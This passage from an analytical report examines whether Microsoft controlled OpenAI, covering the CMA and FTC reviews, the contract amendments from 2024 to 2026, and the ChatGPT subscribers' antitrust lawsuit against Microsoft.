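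The CMA concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. The board had dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to the partnership, and Microsoft then had very little direct contact with the directors. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but Microsoft did not act alone, and its views on the new directors were not decisive.

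The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control. It needed only to believe that there "may be" a merger to send the case for an in-depth investigation, so its refusal to do so is fairly strong evidence against the claim that Microsoft ran OpenAI. It is weaker evidence about the past, because the CMA judged the partnership "in its current form" in March 2025 and relied particularly on recent changes that had reduced OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for computing. The CMA also said its decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns, because it had no power to consider that question.

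Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove blamed politics for the decision, telling the BBC that large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator", according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The government was pressing regulators to support economic growth at the time. But the CMA had been collecting documents and submissions for 15 months, so the one-day inquiry was less hasty than it looks. The many deletions from the published text are a better reason for doubt, because they cover much of the evidence on how Microsoft applied pressure and prevent outsiders from checking where the CMA set the threshold.

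### The FTC's study

The FTC, where Miller was then working, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic in a 6(b) study, which did not require it to decide whether there had been a merger. The five companies supplied information until September 2024, and the staff published their report in January 2025. To protect trade secrets, the staff often wrote only that "at least one" partnership had a given feature, so it is unclear whether many of the findings apply to Microsoft.

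At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of its partner's important decisions, and at least one could have its executives advise the partner. The FTC staff thought such rights might allow influence, but found that companies used them to differing degrees. The staff were more specific about boards, noting that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had been a director of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years, until March 2023. Unlike the observer in the groups' December 2023 letter, Hoffman was a full director, but he had left OpenAI's board nine months before the letter, and Microsoft had not appointed him.

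The staff also examined the developers' promises to buy cloud services from their investors. One cloud company had said publicly that a separate team negotiated these commitments, but internal documents suggested that several companies saw the investment and the cloud spending as linked. One of these companies listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another calculated that it would at least recover the cost of its equipment if the developer ran out of money, because it could rent the machines to others or use them itself.

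Leaving a cloud supplier can be slow even where the contract allows it. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move its services to Azure, and changes to its public code suggest the work was still going on 17 months later. Software written for one kind of chip may need rewriting for another, and Amazon and Google offer the chips they design only through their own clouds. OpenAI faced the exclusivity clause as well as these technical difficulties.

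The staff worried about the cloud companies' access to sensitive information because all three were also building their own AI models. One saw weekly revenue figures and customer updates from its partner. One described its partnership as a "crystal ball" that showed what machines AI developers would need in future years. A document from one of the five companies mentioned the risk of cloud providers "cloning" their partners' research. An ordinary supplier would rarely see so much of a competitor's business. The staff did not find that any company had misused the information and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

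The commissioners disagreed about how far the staff should have gone. Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner who became the FTC's chairman three days later, voted to publish the report but dissented from the chapter on the partnerships' possible effects on competition. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the chapter or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican, joined him. They had a point about the predictions, which the staff themselves hedged heavily, but the chapter also contains facts, such as the slow move to Azure, that do not depend on any forecast. Ferguson still wanted the FTC to make sure that large technology companies did not control AI developers in order to blunt competition from them.

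Economic Liberties had welcomed the start of the study, but no response from the group to the staff report has come to light.

### The wider investigation and hiring deals

The FTC opened a wider antitrust investigation of Microsoft in late 2024. In January 2026 it announced an inquiry into hiring deals, in which a large company recruits a start-up's key staff and licenses its technology instead of buying the business. Neither step is a finding against the OpenAI partnership, but Microsoft made such a deal in March 2024 with Inflection, the developer of the chatbot Pi, and put Inflection's chief executive in charge of its own consumer AI.

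German law can treat a deal of this kind as a merger. The Bundeskartellamt (2024) concluded that hiring Inflection's workforce and agreeing terms to use its intellectual property amounted to a de facto takeover. The same reasoning would probably have applied to OpenAI if Microsoft had carried out its November 2023 plan to hire nearly all the staff, since it already had a licence to the technology. That would have given the German authority the deeper link it had looked for but not found two months earlier.

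## Have later changes to the deal loosened Microsoft's hold on OpenAI?

Between July 2024 and April 2026, Microsoft gave up its seat in OpenAI's boardroom, its position as OpenAI's only cloud supplier and its exclusive licence. In return it got a licence that runs to 2032, about 27% of a reorganised OpenAI, and a promise of $250 billion in further cloud purchases. Microsoft can now block much less of what OpenAI does than it could in 2023, but it earns far more from the company.

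### The boardroom and the first break in exclusivity

Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, eight months after Altman had announced the seat. Its deputy general counsel, Keith Dolliver, wrote to OpenAI that the seat had provided insight into the board "without compromising its independence" and was no longer necessary, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Antitrust Worries Pull Microsoft from OpenAI's Board*. Dolliver did not mention regulators, but an anonymous source at the FTC told Reuters that Microsoft saw "significant potential antitrust exposure" and wanted to address it early. Apple, which many had expected to take a similar seat after agreeing to connect Siri to ChatGPT, dropped the idea at the same time.

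The contracts did not change, but Microsoft lost the access to the board's papers that the advocacy groups had objected to in December 2023. OpenAI replaced Microsoft's observer seat on the board with regular meetings to update Microsoft and Apple on its business. Microsoft probably still learned a good deal, though OpenAI could now choose what to tell it.

The first large change to the contracts came on 21 January 2025, when Microsoft (2025) announced that it would no longer be the exclusive supplier of OpenAI's new computing capacity. It kept a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the work on any new data centre first and could go to another company, such as Oracle, only if Microsoft declined. The change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that OpenAI, Oracle and others announced at the White House that day, as GeekWire reported.

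A supplier with a right of first refusal can still take any contract it wants, and it gets an early look at the customer's plans. Unlike an exclusive supplier, it cannot hold the customer back when its own machines run short. Microsoft also wrote that it "has approved" OpenAI's ability to build more capacity, mainly for research and training, which implies that OpenAI had needed permission. Most of the other terms were to continue until 2030. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's technology, the two companies kept sharing revenue in both directions, and OpenAI could still offer its API, the interface through which other businesses use its models, only on Azure. OpenAI also committed to a large new purchase of Azure services.

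### OpenAI's threat of an antitrust complaint

OpenAI next wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that can issue ordinary shares while pursuing a stated public purpose. Investors, including SoftBank, had made part of their funding conditional on the change. Missing the 31 December 2025 deadline could have cost OpenAI as much as $20 billion, according to Outlook Business' *Cracks in Microsoft‑OpenAI Partnership*. But Microsoft wanted a larger share of the new company than OpenAI would give it.

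Microsoft and OpenAI also disagreed about Windsurf, a coding start-up that OpenAI planned to buy for $3 billion. Microsoft's contract gave it access to all of OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI didn't want Windsurf's technology to go to Microsoft, which sold a competing product, GitHub Copilot.

During these talks, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed a "nuclear option" of publicly accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour. They considered asking federal regulators to review the contract for antitrust violations and running a public campaign alongside. No such complaint has come to light. The report is poor evidence that Microsoft broke the law, because the executives could have used the threat to get better terms. It does suggest that people inside OpenAI found the contract restrictive enough to make the accusation believable, although Microsoft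 had described the partners as "independent companies" in January 2024.

### The October 2025 restructuring

On 28 October 2025, Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's restructuring and received a stake of roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). The percentage is "as-converted", which means it counts every interest that can become ordinary shares as if it already had. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, which brought in new owners, Microsoft would have had 32.5%.

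The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company, so Microsoft cannot outvote it. But the new structure may give shareholders more say in how OpenAI is governed, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*. In 2023 a Microsoft spokesperson insisted that it owned no portion of OpenAI. Microsoft can no longer use that defence, and the companies now call it "a major shareholder".

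Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, about 19 times the $13 billion that Microsoft had promised to invest. Much like the "circular spending" that FTC staff had described, the commitment ties up money that OpenAI might have spent with other suppliers, but it does not stop OpenAI from using them too.

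Microsoft gained most in its rights to OpenAI's technology. Those rights had previously excluded AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. Nolan reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which would have given OpenAI a way out of the contract. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products now run through 2032 and cover models built after AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods ends in 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI. Microsoft may also pursue AGI alone or with other partners, which makes it a more direct competitor to OpenAI while it can still study much of OpenAI's research.

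OpenAI gained freedoms too. It could develop some products with other companies, release certain models for anyone to download, and keep its consumer hardware out of Microsoft's licence. It could also offer non-API products on any cloud and sell API access to US national security customers whatever cloud they used.

The technology analyst Zeus Kerravala told Nolan that Microsoft had traded cloud exclusivity, "something it was struggling to meet anyway", for long-term access to OpenAI's technology. Most of that exclusivity had already ended in January, but OpenAI's promise to buy only from Microsoft was worth less to Microsoft once it could not supply everything OpenAI wanted.

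Several nonprofit groups lobbied the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block the restructuring. They argued that OpenAI had drifted from its charitable mission, which is a different complaint from the antitrust one. No known statement by Economic Liberties addresses the restructuring or the agreement that followed in April 2026.

### Amazon's investment and the April 2026 agreement

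On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's largest competitor in cloud computing. Amazon had invested $50 billion by the end of July for a stake of roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement on the day of the announcement that the October terms had not changed. Microsoft kept its exclusive licence and would receive a share of the revenue that OpenAI earned through other clouds, including Amazon's. Azure remained the only cloud that could host what OpenAI (2026) called "stateless" API calls, which the system answers without keeping any memory of earlier ones. In October the companies had described API exclusivity in general terms, without the word "stateless". Although they presented the narrower wording as a restatement,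 it seems to let Amazon host services that do keep memory, such as AI agents that work on a task for days.

Most of these limits ended two months later. Under the agreement OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, OpenAI can offer all its products on any cloud. They still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same models to Microsoft's competitors. The analyst Mary Jo Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, described this as Microsoft's "official permission" and noted that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google.

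The companies also changed how they share revenue. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI will pay Microsoft the same percentage as before through 2030, up to an undisclosed total cap. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so reaching AGI would not end them early. This helps Microsoft if AGI arrives before 2030, and the cap helps OpenAI if its sales grow quickly.

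| Term | 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing supply | Azure only | Any supplier, plus $250 billion of further Azure purchases | Any supplier, with Azure as primary cloud |
| Sales through other clouds | None | Allowed, except for most API access | Allowed for all products, but Azure gets them first |
| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, without AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
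| Revenue sharing | Both ways | Both ways, until experts verify AGI | OpenAI pays Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's interest | Capped share of profits | About 27% of the company | About 27% of the company |

No later amendment has come to light, but Microsoft's accounts have since shown how much it earns from OpenAI. Microsoft took $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the financial year to June 2026, according to CentrumXP's *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*. The figure covers Azure services and the revenue share, and OpenAI still owed $6 billion. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft took another $10 billion in the next quarter, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox, or from search and advertising.

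A supplier that gets a ninth of its revenue from one customer has a lot to lose by antagonising it. These sums therefore show that the companies depend on each other, but are weak evidence that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

Microsoft's accounting also suggests that it does not see itself as controlling OpenAI. Om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026) noted that Microsoft reports its interest in OpenAI by the equity method. American companies generally use this method when they have significant influence over another company without controlling it. By the end of March 2026, Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised.

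### Was OpenAI free to leave, or did it need permission?

These changes may suggest that Microsoft never controlled OpenAI. In 21 months, OpenAI removed nearly every restriction that critics had complained about. It bought computing power from Oracle and Google, took $50 billion from Amazon, and considered reporting Microsoft, its largest investor, to the government. A parent company would not normally let a subsidiary do any of this.

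OpenAI's later freedom is weak evidence of how free it was in January 2023, because it had far more bargaining power in 2025, when investors were competing to fund it. Antitrust pressure may also have helped loosen Microsoft's hold. Microsoft left the board while several authorities were examining the partnership, and it gave up exclusivity on new capacity six weeks before the CMA closed its inquiry. Nobody has shown that Microsoft made the second change to satisfy the CMA, but the company had good reason to want to look less powerful.

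The restructuring can also be read as evidence of Microsoft's continued hold on OpenAI. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent, which fits the 2019 memo giving Microsoft approval rights over changes to the company's structure. Nolan described the talks, which took nearly a year, as OpenAI's main obstacle. With $20 billion at risk, OpenAI could not simply wait. Microsoft's veto over the restructuring seems to have won it concessions on other matters. It came away with two more years of rights to the technology, protection against an early declaration of AGI and a very large cloud contract.

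Microsoft's veto over OpenAI's structure gave it real power, but it did not let Microsoft choose OpenAI's products or suppliers, and Microsoft had to give up its right of first refusal to get what it wanted. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could also have gone to court to oppose the restructuring. California's attorney general obtained promises about safety and about OpenAI staying in the state, but that does not mean California runs OpenAI. The episode fits the CMA's finding of a high degree of material influence better than it fits de facto control.

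The trial of Musk's lawsuit does not settle the question, because its most useful evidence about Microsoft, such as the text messages about new directors, dates from before these changes. Prasad Krishnamurthy, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the trial might be remembered as the first antitrust case of the AI era, although the jury was considering a dispute about OpenAI's charitable purpose. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI’s Future* (2026), he argued that the real issue was whether leading AI companies would become independent competitors or stay dependent on the technology giants for money and computers. He also warned that if the authorities had barred Microsoft from investing in OpenAI, it might have spent the money on its own AI instead. On this view, a company can be dependent without anyone controlling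 it, and merger law is poorly suited to the problem.

### The ChatGPT subscribers' lawsuit

Exclusivity might have done harm even if Microsoft never controlled OpenAI. Eleven ChatGPT subscribers made that argument in *Bryant v. Microsoft*, a proposed class action they filed against Microsoft alone in a California federal court on 13 October 2025.

In Bathaee Dunne's *Class Action Complaint* (2025), they argue that Microsoft controlled the supply of computing power ChatGPT needs to answer each question, while also preparing a competing product, Copilot. By keeping OpenAI short of computing power, they say, Microsoft limited what OpenAI could sell, which raised prices and left subscribers with a slower and poorer service.

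The subscribers' main evidence is a drop in OpenAI's prices after Microsoft eased the restriction, which they call a natural experiment. They allege that in early 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek had started a price war, OpenAI was still charging 136 to 200 times as much as its competitors per token, the small unit of text AI companies use to bill developers. In June 2025 Microsoft let OpenAI buy computing power from Google, and OpenAI's token prices "immediately dropped 80%".

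It is not a very clean test, because DeepSeek's low prices were putting pressure on OpenAI at the same time, and AI companies often cut prices as their models become cheaper to run. The plaintiffs also bought monthly subscriptions, not tokens. One was paying $20 a month when she cancelled in June 2024, and others were still paying $20 in October 2025, after the supposed restriction had eased. So they have to argue that the service was worse than it should have been, which is harder to measure.

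Microsoft asked the court to dismiss the case in December 2025. The filing quoted in MLex's *Microsoft, OpenAI move to dismiss US antitrust claims* (2025) called the theory "fact-free" and said it "makes no economic sense". Microsoft had a reason to want OpenAI to sell more, since it took a share of OpenAI's revenue and charged it for computing. It might still have accepted lower sales at OpenAI to give Copilot time to catch up, but the subscribers would need evidence that it did. Kerravala's remark that Microsoft was struggling to meet demand suggests a simpler explanation for any shortage, which is that Microsoft, as the exclusive supplier, limited OpenAI's output without intending to.

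At a hearing in April 2026, Microsoft's lawyers added that OpenAI alone set the subscription price and that the subscribers had bought nothing from Microsoft. They also argued that the agreement concerned cloud services, but the alleged harm was in the consumer AI market. If the case continued, they wanted it sent to private arbitration, because ChatGPT's users accept arbitration when they sign up. The subscribers replied that they had never agreed to arbitrate with Microsoft. Judge P. Casey Pitts seemed to sympathise, saying it was "unclear" to him why he would have to consider the agreement with OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *'A secret agreement'*.

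Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reported that Pitts dismissed the antitrust claim in September 2026 but refused to send the case to arbitration. The outcome alone does not show whether he rejected the idea that exclusivity had restricted OpenAI's output, or only thought that ChatGPT subscribers were too far removed from the cloud contract to sue over it.
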